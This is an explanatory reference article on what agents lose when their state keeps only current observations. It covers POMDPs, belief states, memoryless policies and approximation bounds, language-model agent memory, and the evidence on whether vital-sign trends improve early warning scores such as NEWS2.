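# What agents lose when their state representation discards how the situation evolved

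## What an agent's state keeps of the past

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is anything that repeatedly takes in information about a situation and chooses an action. Examples include a program that recommends drug doses, the software that steers a driverless car, and a language model working through a long task on a computer. Most agents act on a summary of what has happened so far rather than the complete record, and often the summary covers only the present. Such a summary is enough to choose the right action unless two situations look the same now but arose differently and call for different actions.

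An agent whose state holds only current readings cannot distinguish between situations that reached the same readings in different ways. For example, two patients in intensive care might each have a mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) of 65 mmHg. One patient's pressure was 85 an hour ago and has been falling since, while the other's was 50 and has been rising under the current treatment. A doctor would probably look for the cause of the first patient's fall, and perhaps start a drug that tightens the blood vessels, but might well leave the second patient's treatment unchanged. A program that receives only the current pressure has to treat the two patients alike, whatever rule it follows. Adding more current measurements might not help, since the patients' heart rates and temperatures could also match.

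### Terms and symbols

At each moment $t$ the agent receives an **observation** $o_t$, which is whatever it measures or reads at that moment, and then takes an action $a_t$. The **history** $h_t$, or trajectory, is the full sequence of observations and actions up to now:

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

A **state representation** $z_t$ is the summary of the history that the agent uses to choose its next action. A **policy** $\pi$ maps a state to an action, $a_t = \pi(z_t)$. A **snapshot** is a state representation that uses only the current or most recent observations. The simplest snapshot is the current observation alone, $z_t = o_t$, which here is the single reading of 65.

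Histories grow with every step, so agents rarely compute the summary afresh. They update the old one:

$$z_{t+1} = \phi(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, call any running summary of this form an agent state. It may be a window of recent observations, a few counters, or the internal memory of a neural network. Because of this form, once the update rule $\phi$ drops information, the agent cannot recover it unless it happens to observe it again.

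A state has the **Markov property** when, given the present state and action, the past adds nothing to the prediction of what follows:

$$P(o_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) = P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The reading of 65 lacks this property, because someone who also knew the previous reading could predict the next one better. A Markov decision process models a world in which the agent sees a state with the Markov property at every step. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) write in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that the agent in such a world may be very unsure what its actions will do but is never unsure what state it is in.

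For hospitals and roads, by contrast, the standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the world has an underlying situation $s_t$ that obeys the Markov property but that the agent never sees. The model consists of a set of situations $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $T(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$, a reward $R(s,a)$, a set of observations $\Omega$, and a rule $O(s',a,o)$ for the probability of observing $o$ on arriving in $s'$. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) uses patient care as its opening example. The disease is the hidden situation, symptoms and test results are the observations, and the doctor can wait, order a test or operate. Ordering a test counts as an action, though it mostly yields information.

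**Aliasing** occurs when two histories that call for different actions receive the same state. A snapshot of current pressure aliases the two patients. A summary has to merge some histories to be shorter than the full record, and patients who differ only in what they had for breakfast can usually share a state. The harm from aliasing depends on how often histories that call for different actions are merged and how much harm a wrong action does.

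### The belief state

One summary loses nothing that matters for the decision, at least in principle. The **belief state** is a probability distribution over the hidden situation, given everything so far:

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t).$$

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra illustrate belief, the probability the agent assigns to being in each cell, with a corridor of four cells in a row. The third cell from the west is the goal, and the other three look exactly alike. The agent can try to move east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into an end wall leaves the agent where it was. At first the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three plain cells, so the belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It moves east and does not see the goal. From cell 2 it would probably have reached the goal, so it probably did not start there, and the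 belief becomes (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). It moves east again and still does not see the goal. The belief becomes (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736), so the agent is now probably in the cell at the east end.

The agent has observed a plain cell all three times, so if it kept only the current observation, it would have no reason to change its move, even though the best move has changed. At the start, east is the better bet because two of the three possible cells lie west of the goal. After two steps east that don't reach the goal, a step west has about a 0.68 chance of reaching it, based on the last belief, and another step east has about a 0.22 chance.

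The update behind those numbers is Bayes' rule. If the agent holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and observes $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The agent updates its belief by applying the likely effects of its action to the old belief, weighting each resulting situation by how well it accounts for the new observation, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one.

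The belief state is enough because, in a POMDP, the past influences the future only through the present hidden situation. The history can help the agent only by indicating what that situation is, and the belief already holds everything the history indicates about it. Updating the belief requires only the old belief, the action and the new observation, so the agent can discard the history. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions for a summary of this quality: together with the next action, it must predict both the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. An agent whose summary meets both conditions can do as well as one that remembers everything. The belief state meets them, but a window of the last few observations in general does not.

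Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent needs the whole distribution over situations, not just the most probable one, because an agent that is lost should know that it is lost and perhaps ask for directions. Hauskrecht notes that a belief about the present situation is no longer sufficient when observations or actions are delayed. A laboratory result from blood drawn two hours ago is presumably an example, since interpreting it requires a belief about the patient's state when the blood was drawn.

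The bigger problem is that the update requires $T$ and $O$, and nobody has a complete model of how a patient with sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection) will respond to treatment. In *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) instead trained a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. The network reads each observation and action in turn and learns to predict the patient's next observation from its memory, which then serves as the state. Like a Markov state, the memory is meant to hold everything from the past that helps predict the future, but this isn't guaranteed, because the network keeps only what it learned to use for prediction.

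Language-model agents mostly keep the record itself. At each step the software feeds the whole text of the interaction back to the model, which works until the text outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Some recent designs carry a written belief forward instead. In *ABBEL* (2025), the model starts a game with a note that it has no beliefs yet, acts on the instructions and the note, and rewrites the note after each observation. According to *Agent-BRACE* (2026), a plain prose note tends to reduce the distribution over possible states to one best guess. Its model instead maintains a set of separate claims that express its uncertainty. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a separate program updates the beliefs using Bayes' rule, and the resulting probabilities are the only context the language model gets when it decides. The same paper observes that a text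 record can be too coarse, when it omits something that matters, or too fine, when accidents of wording lead the model to treat equivalent situations differently.

### What a snapshot can lose

The lost information falls roughly into three categories: the direction and speed of change, accumulated amounts, and past events that still constrain the agent. This grouping is specific to this reference, and the categories can overlap.

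The two patients lose direction and speed. A single frame from a car's camera likewise does not show whether a pedestrian at the kerb is stepping into the road or back out of it. For a language-model agent repairing a program, twelve failing tests are progress if there were forty an hour ago and a setback if there were three. The classic demonstration is the video game Pong, in which a single screen shows where the ball is but not where it is going. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, therefore class the one-screen game as partially observed. The usual remedy was to give the network the last four screens at once. With four screens, Hausknecht and Stone could not identify any game in an earlier benchmark of 49 Atari games that was still partially observed. The remedy suits games in which everything important moves quickly and on screen.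 The velocity it gives is also only approximate, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Some amounts build up over a longer period than a short window of history covers. A patient with sepsis may receive intravenous fluid for days, and Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warn in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that too much of it can collect in the tissues and later damage organs. An agent that sees only the latest bag knows little about the total. On a long mountain descent, a car's brakes heat up while the road ahead looks the same as it did at the top. A language-model agent can use up its spending limit through a hundred small purchases, each harmless on its own.

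Some single events still matter after the current situation no longer shows any trace of them. Examples include a patient's bad reaction to penicillin years ago, a sign two kilometres back that lowered the speed limit, a user's instruction at the start of a task that no email should go to customers, and a command that the agent tried and that will fail again. Trends and totals don't capture these events, so the agent has to keep the facts themselves, even though it may need each one only once, much later. Compaction, which replaces an agent's earlier text with a shorter version, is most likely to lose this kind of fact.

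### History inside a snapshot

A state can carry information about the past without containing many time steps. A single row of current values can hold much of that information if someone includes it. For example, a speedometer reading gives a rate of change, and the running total on a fluid chart gives an accumulation. If the two patients' records had included the change in pressure over the last hour, the snapshot would have been enough to tell them apart.

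Published lists of variables for sepsis treatment differ in how much of the past they keep. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) represents the patient in each four-hour period as a row of 44 numbers, including total fluid given, total urine output and the running balance between fluid in and fluid out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) includes total fluid output but no total for fluid given. The 46 features in *medR* (2026) include urine output and an organ failure score that covers 24 hours, but no cumulative fluid total. All three describe a patient by a row of values at one time step, but only the 2024 list gives a policy the total volume of fluid already given, which a doctor would want to know before ordering more.

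The data alone cannot settle which parts of the past a state should keep. For a drug that raises blood pressure, Gottesman and colleagues ask whether the state should hold the last dose, the cumulative dose or every dose, and answer that it depends on the clinical problem. They also grouped patients' current measurements into 100 clusters, treated the cluster as the whole state, and learned a treatment policy from it. When they repeated the clustering from four other random starting points, the new policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices. This shows that a summary that looks harmless can largely determine what the policy recommends. The experiment does not isolate the effect of missing history, since the clusters also lose detail about the patient's current measurements.

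An agent's state can also cover many steps when its input covers only one. Hausknecht and Stone made a version of Pong in which each screen had an even chance of being blank, and trained a recurrent network that saw one screen at a time. The network still played well. No single screen showed the ball's velocity, so the network had to infer it using information kept from earlier screens.

The clearest evidence for language-model agents comes from Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*. They searched automatically for small programs that update a compact state after every step of text-based household and science tasks. The language model then acted on that state instead of the full history. The resulting programs track, for example, which cupboards the agent has searched, what it is holding, which objects are clean and which actions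 have failed. Over 254 new tasks, agents with these states succeeded 82% of the time, against 80% with the full history, a difference too small to be meaningful. Agents given a window of recent steps, cut for each type of task to about the same length as the compact state, succeeded only 72% of the time. In the simplest household task, finding an object and putting it somewhere, the success rate was 25 percentage points higher with the compact state than with a window of the last two steps.

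For two of the ten types of task, the best program the search found was a list of the last 40 steps, so it had no advantage over a plain window. In the other eight, Chittepu and colleagues hid one part of the state at a time from the model to test its effect. Hiding the goal made no measurable difference, because the task instructions already stated it. When they hid the marks that recorded which objects were already clean, success on the cleaning task fell from 73% to 4%, because the agent found the object, picked it up, and kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps.

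## When the present is enough, and what it costs when it is not

Suppose that many patients in a ward have a mean arterial pressure of 65 right now. In some of them the pressure is falling and in the others it is recovering. A doctor can give each patient a drug or hold off. In this invented example, the chance of a good outcome depends on the direction and the treatment:

| Pressure | With the drug | Without the drug |
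|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Recovering | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A policy that uses the previous reading gives the drug only to the falling patients. If the two groups are the same size, the average chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.925. A snapshot policy has to do the same thing for everyone. Treating everyone gives an average of 0.85 and treating no one gives 0.775, so the best snapshot policy treats everyone and does 0.075 worse than the policy that uses the previous reading. The recovering patients bear all the loss, because they get a drug they would be better off without.

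Suppose that only 10% of the patients are falling. The policy that uses the history achieves 0.945. The best snapshot policy now treats no one and achieves 0.915, so the average loss has shrunk to 0.03. A trial with a few hundred patients on each policy could easily miss a difference that small. But each falling patient now has a 0.60 chance of a good outcome instead of 0.90. Among 1,000 patients, that means about 30 extra bad outcomes, all among the 100 who were falling.

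If a share $p$ of the patients is falling, treating no one loses $0.30p$ on average and treating everyone loses $0.15(1-p)$. The best snapshot policy loses whichever is smaller:

$$L(p) = \min\{\,0.30\,p,\;\; 0.15\,(1-p)\,\}.$$

The average loss peaks at 0.10, when a third of the patients are falling. As falling patients become rarer than that, the average shrinks towards zero, reaching 0.003 when 1% are falling, but each falling patient still loses 0.30. A good average can therefore hide a severe loss in a small group, which in safety work is often the group that matters most. Evaluators can find that loss only by scoring the falling patients separately.

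Giving the agent the history does not always fix this. Suppose 10% of the patients are falling, and the earlier reading is noisy and identifies a patient's direction correctly only 80% of the time. Treating every patient who appears to be falling gives an average of 0.912, slightly worse than treating no one, so a policy trained to maximise the average would ignore the trend. Yet acting on it would raise the falling patients' chance from 0.60 to 0.84, while lowering each recovering patient's chance by 0.03. At 90% accuracy, acting on the trend also improves the average, to about 0.929. How much an agent uses its history therefore depends on both what it can see and how its objective weighs rare harms.

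In other cases, an agent can decide just as well from the snapshot alone. If the drug gave recovering patients a 0.97 chance, everyone should get it, whatever their direction. The direction would still help predict outcomes, since treated patients would do better if they were recovering. Statistical tests of the Markov property check whether the history improves prediction, so a state can fail such a test and still support the best decisions.

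### Policies without memory

A memoryless policy chooses each action from the current observation alone. In the ward, where the doctor decides once, choosing at random would not help, because the result would fall between treating everyone and treating no one. When an agent makes a series of decisions, however, choosing at random can help, and the agent can lose much more by having no memory.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows both effects in a world with two situations that look identical. In each situation, one action earns a reward of $R$ and moves the world to the other situation, while the other action earns $-R$ and leaves the world where it is. The action that earns $R$ in one situation earns $-R$ in the other. An agent that knew the situation would switch actions at every step and always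 earn $R$. A memoryless agent that always takes the same action earns $R$ at most once and then $-R$ at every step.

To add up rewards over an endless series of steps, researchers usually multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent with full knowledge then collects $R/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The agent that repeats one action collects at best $R - \gamma R/(1-\gamma)$, so it loses

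$$\frac{2\gamma R}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the totals are 10 and −8. Since $R$ can be any size, an agent's loss from confusing just two situations has no upper limit. Singh and colleagues conclude that performance need not decline gradually as a problem departs from the Markov property.

An agent that tosses a coin at each step earns 0 on average, far better than −8 but well short of 10. An agent that alternates between the two actions does nearly as well as one with full knowledge. At worst, its first action is wrong and it earns $R$ on every step after that, for a total of 8. It only has to remember its last action.

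Sinha and Mahajan prove more generally that, whatever state representation an agent uses, it gains nothing by choosing at random if its policy may change from one step to the next. Random choice helps only when the agent must apply the same policy at every step, so a step counter can replace it. In one of their examples, the agent sees nothing, and the best unchanging policy is to take one of the two actions with probability about 0.39. In another, random choice adds almost nothing, while a step counter raises the total from about 4 to 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

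These examples are extreme by design, and a memoryless policy often does reasonably well. In *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022), the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best full-history policy on 60% of the test problems. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites experiments that cast doubt on how often randomized memoryless policies beat deterministic ones. A good memoryless policy can still be hard to find. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

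Missing memory also distorts what an agent learns from experience. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, the agent estimates the value of an observation from the next reward plus its current estimate for the next observation. Singh and colleagues describe two starting points that look different but lead to the same observation. Only one of them reliably leads to a reward of 2 a step later. The simplest version of the method gives both starting points the same value because each leads to the same next observation. The agent therefore fails to learn that one starting point is better, even though it can tell them apart. Versions that average predictions over several steps do learn this.

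Another standard method, Q-learning, estimates the value of each action in each state. In a fully observed world, its final estimates do not depend on how the agent behaved while gathering data, as long as it tried every action in every state often enough. Sinha and Mahajan point out that the estimates do depend on that behavior when the state leaves out relevant history, which is one reason policies learned from hospital records can be biased.

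### Summaries that are nearly good enough

Most agents keep some history and lose some. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, give a limit on how much such an agent can lose. They start from the two conditions under which a summary loses nothing and allow a small error in each. An agent has an **approximate information state** if both relaxed conditions hold for every history $h_t$ and every action $a_t$:

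$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid h_t, a_t] - \hat r(z_t, a_t)\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon,$$

$$d\bigl(P(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),\; \hat P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\bigr) \le \delta.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward the agent predicts from its summary $z_t$, and $\hat P$ is its predicted distribution over the next summary. The predicted reward may be off by at most $\varepsilon$, and the predicted distribution by at most $\delta$, where $d$ measures the distance between two distributions.

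The summary must predict its own future values, but it doesn't have to predict everything the agent will observe. If part of a screen flickers at random and doesn't affect rewards, the summary can omit it. Some summaries that meet the conditions exactly are very small. For example, Subramanian and colleagues describe a machine whose wear can be seen only when someone stops it for inspection. Its operator needs to know only the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then. This summary works even when the rate of wear is unknown, so the operator can learn a maintenance policy from experience without a model of the wear.

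For a summary with errors $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the loss has an upper limit:

$$V(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \;\le\; \frac{2\,(\varepsilon + \gamma\,\rho\,\delta)}{1-\gamma}.$$

$V(h_t)$ is the expected total discounted reward after history $h_t$ for the best policy that uses the full history. $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ is the expected total for an agent that takes whichever action looks best according to its summary and its two predictions. The factor $\rho$ converts an error about the next summary into an error about value, and it is large when the agent's estimates of future reward differ greatly between summaries. The factor of 2 appears because the agent can misestimate both the best achievable total and what its own policy will earn.

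Suppose that each reward lies between 0 and 1, and that $d$ adds up the absolute differences in probability. Then $\rho$ is at most $1/(2(1-\gamma))$, and the limit becomes

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the agent's horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to it. It is also the largest total reward the agent could earn. The table applies the formula with both errors set to 0.01. For $\delta$, this means the predicted probability of any event is off by at most half a percentage point.

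| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Horizon, and largest possible total | Limit on the loss | Limit as a share of the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4.2 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101 | 101% |

With a horizon of 100 steps, the formula's limit on the loss is at least as large as the largest possible total reward, so it guarantees nothing. Most of the limit's growth comes from $\delta$. A wrong prediction of the next summary can affect all later rewards, and the agent can make such an error at every step, so this part of the limit grows with the square of the horizon. An omission that hardly matters over ten steps may therefore matter a great deal over a hundred. The formula gives a worst case, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

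The ward example involves a single decision, so the limit is $2\varepsilon$. With 10% of patients falling, a snapshot predicts a 0.915 chance of a good outcome for an untreated patient. For a falling patient the true chance is 0.60, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.315 and the limit is 0.63. The actual loss for a falling patient is 0.30. Because the conditions cover every history, the limit holds for rare patients as well as common ones. But the prediction error averages only 0.063 over all untreated patients. Learning algorithms usually reduce an average error over their training data, and a low average does not show that $\varepsilon$ is low.

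Training an agent to predict better can still help. Sinha and Mahajan report that in the larger and more complicated grid worlds of one benchmark, agents with recurrent networks performed significantly better when their training also penalised these prediction errors.

### When a short window is enough

A short memory is enough when a few recent steps reveal everything relevant. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022) calls a problem $m$-step decodable if the last $m$ observations, with the actions between them, determine the hidden situation. The ward is 2-step decodable if only the direction of the pressure change matters and the readings are exact. A policy that uses the last two readings then loses nothing by ignoring earlier ones.

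Real readings are noisy, so a window usually leaves some doubt, but it can still be enough if old information gradually stops mattering. To see when this happens, *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) compares two belief states. One is the agent's true belief, which uses the whole history. The other starts $t$ steps ago with every situation equally likely and uses only the actions and observations since then. If the two beliefs end up close, what happened before the window has little effect on what the agent should now believe.

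Golowich and colleagues prove that the beliefs do come together when the observations are informative enough. Their condition, **observability**, requires that for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

$$\lVert O^{\top} b - O^{\top} b' \rVert_1 \;\ge\; \kappa\,\lVert b - b' \rVert_1 .$$

Here $O^{\top} b$ is the distribution of observations that belief $b$ predicts, the double bars add up absolute differences, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. In words, beliefs that differ a lot must predict noticeably different observations. A sensor that reports the true situation half the time and a random one otherwise meets the condition with $\kappa = 1/2$. Apart from constants, the expected distance between the two beliefs after $t$ steps is then at most

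$$(1-\kappa^4)^t\, S,$$

where $S$ is the number of possible hidden situations. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step, so the window needs to grow only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. If each step removed a tenth of the error, for example, 44 steps would make it a hundred times smaller, and another 22 would make it a thousand times smaller. The same argument shows that a policy using only this window can be nearly optimal.

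This condition restricts only the observations, not how the world changes. Golowich and colleagues consider that realistic, because designers often cannot change how a system behaves but can add or improve sensors. Earlier results instead assumed that the world's situations mix quickly whatever the agent does, which makes the past irrelevant. Under assumptions of this kind, *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) finds that the error from cutting off the history also shrinks exponentially with the length kept.

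None of these results covers every kind of missing history. If falling and recovering patients produce the same distribution of current readings, then $\kappa$ is zero and the observability guarantee does not apply. Two readings would distinguish the patients, but the condition is defined for one observation at a time, and Golowich and colleagues leave a multi-step version as an open question. Their guarantee also holds only on average over possible histories. Some observations can push the two beliefs further apart, so a short window could still fail in unusual cases.

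Permanent facts, such as a past bad reaction to penicillin, are harder still. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) remarks that a guarantee for finite windows seems hopeless without some form of forgetting, because the important information could lie arbitrarily far back.

A running summary may succeed where a window fails. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) requires only a rule that guesses the hidden situation from one observation and is right with probability at least $q$, whatever the situation is. For two situations that look identical, tossing a coin is such a rule, with $q = 1/2$. The chance that ten such guesses are all wrong is less than one in a thousand. If the agent knew when its last correct guess occurred, it could work forward from that point and ignore everything earlier. It does not know,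 so it keeps the recent actions and observations, along with the probability that the last correct guess occurred at each recent step.

Dobson and colleagues show that a planner can compute a nearly optimal policy from this summary in reasonable time if $q$ is not too small. The right belief may still depend on the whole history, but the probabilities retain the information the agent needs from it. They also prove that every observable problem meets their condition, and that a computer can find the best $q$ efficiently. Finding the best $\kappa$ is NP-hard.

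### What longer histories cost

Even if more history never hurts an ideal agent, keeping all of it is difficult because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, which researchers call the curse of history. With 10 possible observations and 4 possible actions, there are 40 combinations per step, so a window of two steps has 1,600 possible contents and a window of five steps has more than 100 million. A policy that treats each possible history separately needs a decision for each, and enough data to learn which decision is right.

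Even when an agent has a perfect model of the world, working through every history takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps in the task. For observable problems, Golowich and colleagues reduce this to quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. They also prove, under a standard assumption about the hardness of computation, that no algorithm can reduce it to polynomial time. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) extends the quasipolynomial result to agents that have to learn how the world works.

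Designers often use a recurrent network, which can apply what it learned from one history to similar ones. Subramanian and colleagues note that these networks perform well on benchmarks, but that there is no guarantee of how close the learned policy is to the best one.

An agent can use less memory by keeping a running average instead of a window of recent observations. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) studies states made of exponential moving averages, which give recent observations the most weight. It proves that in certain environments an agent can learn from far less data with these averages than with a window. In the ward, suppose the average gives equal weight to its old value and the new reading. If it stood at 85 for the patient whose readings are falling and 50 for the one who is recovering, a new reading of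 65 would move it to 75 and 57.5. The two patients now have different states, although the agent stores only one number for each. However, the average would soon lose almost all trace of a single event, because each new reading halves the weight of every earlier one.

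## What the direction of vital signs adds to their current values

On an ordinary hospital ward, a nurse measures each patient's vital signs every few hours and converts them into an early warning score, which is meant to show when a patient is getting worse. Most such scores use only the latest measurements. Because hospitals also keep the earlier readings, researchers can check how much those readings would have improved predictions of deterioration.

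### From measurements to points

The standard score in England is the second version of the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS2. It runs from 0 to 20 and combines respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure at each heartbeat), heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness. NHS England requires acute hospitals and ambulance services to use it, according to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (2026). The nurse finds the band that each measurement falls into and adds up the points. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* gives the bands, including these:

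| Vital sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (usual scale) | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |

A patient with a breathing rate of 22 a minute, an oxygen saturation of 95% and a systolic pressure of 106 scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 if everything else is normal. A score of 7 or more calls for an emergency response.

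Two patients with a score of 4 can face very different risks. The total does not show which signs are abnormal, and it can miss large changes within a band. A systolic pressure that falls from 180 to 115 in an afternoon stays in the band that earns no points. The score also ignores what is normal for the patient. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, describe patients with a chronically high respiratory rate, who can set off repeated alerts without getting worse. The same rate could be a sign of deterioration in a patient who was breathing normally that morning.

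### Turning readings into a trend

The simplest trend feature is the difference between the latest reading and the one before. Others are the variability of recent readings, usually their standard deviation, and the worst value so far, which is the lowest for oxygen saturation and usually the highest for respiratory rate. The slope is the steepness of the straight line that best fits the readings. For readings $x_i$ taken at times $t_i$, with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar t$, it is

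$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)(x_i-\bar x)}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}.$$

Suppose a nurse measures two patients' systolic pressure every four hours. Patient A's readings are 136, 130, 123, 114, 104 and 106. Patient B's are 105, 108, 103, 107, 110 and 106. Both now have a pressure of 106 and get one point for it.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Latest difference (mmHg) | +2 | −4 |
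| Slope (mmHg per hour) | −1.7 | +0.1 |
| Standard deviation (mmHg) | 13.0 | 2.4 |
| Lowest value (mmHg) | 104 | 103 |

The latest difference gives the wrong trend for both patients, since A's pressure has dropped by 30 over 20 hours and B's has hardly changed. The lowest value does not distinguish them. The slope and the standard deviation do, but the standard deviation would be just as large if A's pressure had been rising instead.

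The accuracy of a slope depends on how many readings there are, how far apart they are, and how much error each one carries. If each reading has a random error of about 5 mmHg, the six readings give a slope with a typical error of 0.3 mmHg per hour, small enough to leave no doubt about A's fall. With only two readings, the error is about 0.9 if they are eight hours apart and about 7 if they are one hour apart, which is too large to detect a fall of 1.7. Wards often have few readings. *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* (2023) notes that most early warning protocols specify measurements only once every eight hours.

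### How much the trend adds

Little research has examined trends in ward patients' vital signs, although doctors and nurses look at them every day. In *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration*, Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues (2019) searched four medical databases in late 2017 for studies in which staff measured adults' vital signs at intervals rather than continuously. Only two studies qualified out of 7,366 references. Both analysed old records, and the reviewers judged their risk of bias moderate and the certainty of their evidence low or very low. The reviewers concluded that trends probably add something to current values and that the question needs well-controlled trials.

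The larger of the two, *The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration* (Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson, 2016), used 269,999 admissions to five hospitals to predict cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death on the ward. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with one of these outcomes than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5. A model with only current vital signs reached 0.74, and adding trends raised this to 0.78.

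This comparison bears directly on the two patients with a pressure of 106, because the model with trends also had the current values. Churpek and colleagues also tested the vital signs one at a time, adding one trend feature to the current value. Brekke and colleagues list the results:

| Vital sign | AUC, current value only | AUC with the best trend feature | Best feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 0.70 | 0.73 | Highest earlier value |
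| Heart rate | 0.63 | 0.66 | Slope |
| Systolic pressure | 0.61 | 0.64 | Slope |
| Oxygen saturation | 0.59 | 0.63 | Lowest earlier value |
| Temperature | 0.57 | 0.58 | Slope, variability or latest difference |

Averaged over all the vital signs, adding the slope raised the AUC by 0.013, and adding the lowest earlier value raised it by 0.012. Adding the change since the previous reading, the most obvious way to include history in a snapshot, was one of the least useful methods. It lowered the AUC by 0.002, presumably because two readings contain so much noise.

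Brekke and colleagues' second study covered 44,531 medical admissions to a Canadian hospital and compared the first five days of each stay with the last five. Respiratory scores rose during the stay in patients who died and fell in those who survived, but patients varied so much that none of the trends was statistically significant. The patients who died had stayed eight days on average, so the first and last five days must often have overlapped.

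A later study with more regular data, *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality* (Loisa, Kallonen and colleagues, 2022), followed 11,331 adults on 45 wards of three Finnish hospitals for their first three days. The researchers calculated each patient's daily median score, using the original NEWS, and then recorded deaths. Among the 110 patients (1.0%) who died between days 4 and 7, the median score rose from 5 on the first day to 6 on the third, while among survivors it fell from 1.5 to 1. The pattern was similar for the 250 patients (2.2%) who died by day 14 and the 344 (3.0%) who died by day 21.

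These results are weaker evidence for trends than they look. Loisa and colleagues grouped patients by whether they died, not by whether their scores rose, so the study gives no death rate for rising or falling scores. Scores rose in some survivors and fell in some patients who died. The groups' scores were also far apart from the start, and the third-day scores alone (6 against 1) would have separated them well.

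Several other studies compare patients who started out alike rather than patients who are alike now. In an Irish study that Brekke and colleagues summarise, 10% of patients whose risk score rose the day after admission died in hospital, compared with 1.1% of the others. But if two patients start with the same score and only one's rises, that patient also has the higher current score, so the current scores alone would be enough to tell them apart.

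In *Impact of dynamic parameter of trends in vital signs* (Tanii, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024), a model using blood pressure, heart rate and respiratory rate from one to two days before a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care reached an AUC of 0.850. Adding the later change in respiratory rate raised the AUC to 0.917, but using the worst values from the last eight hours, without any trend, gave 0.925. An old reading plus the change since then equals the new reading, so most of the apparent gain from the trend could come from giving the model more recent information.

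### Reasons to expect less

The gain also depends on what the snapshot already contains. In *Does adding risk-trends to survival models improve in-hospital mortality predictions?*, Wong, Taljaard and colleagues (2011) took a model that estimated each patient's risk of death every day from age, other illnesses, intensive care status and recent procedures, and added measures of how that risk had been changing. Three of the measures were clearly associated with death, but the model's AUC rose only from 0.8790 to 0.8801. With about 160,000 hospital stays, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. The original model already included some history, such as the days since the last major procedure, and it did not use vital signs, so the result does not rule out a larger gain from trends in blood pressure or breathing.

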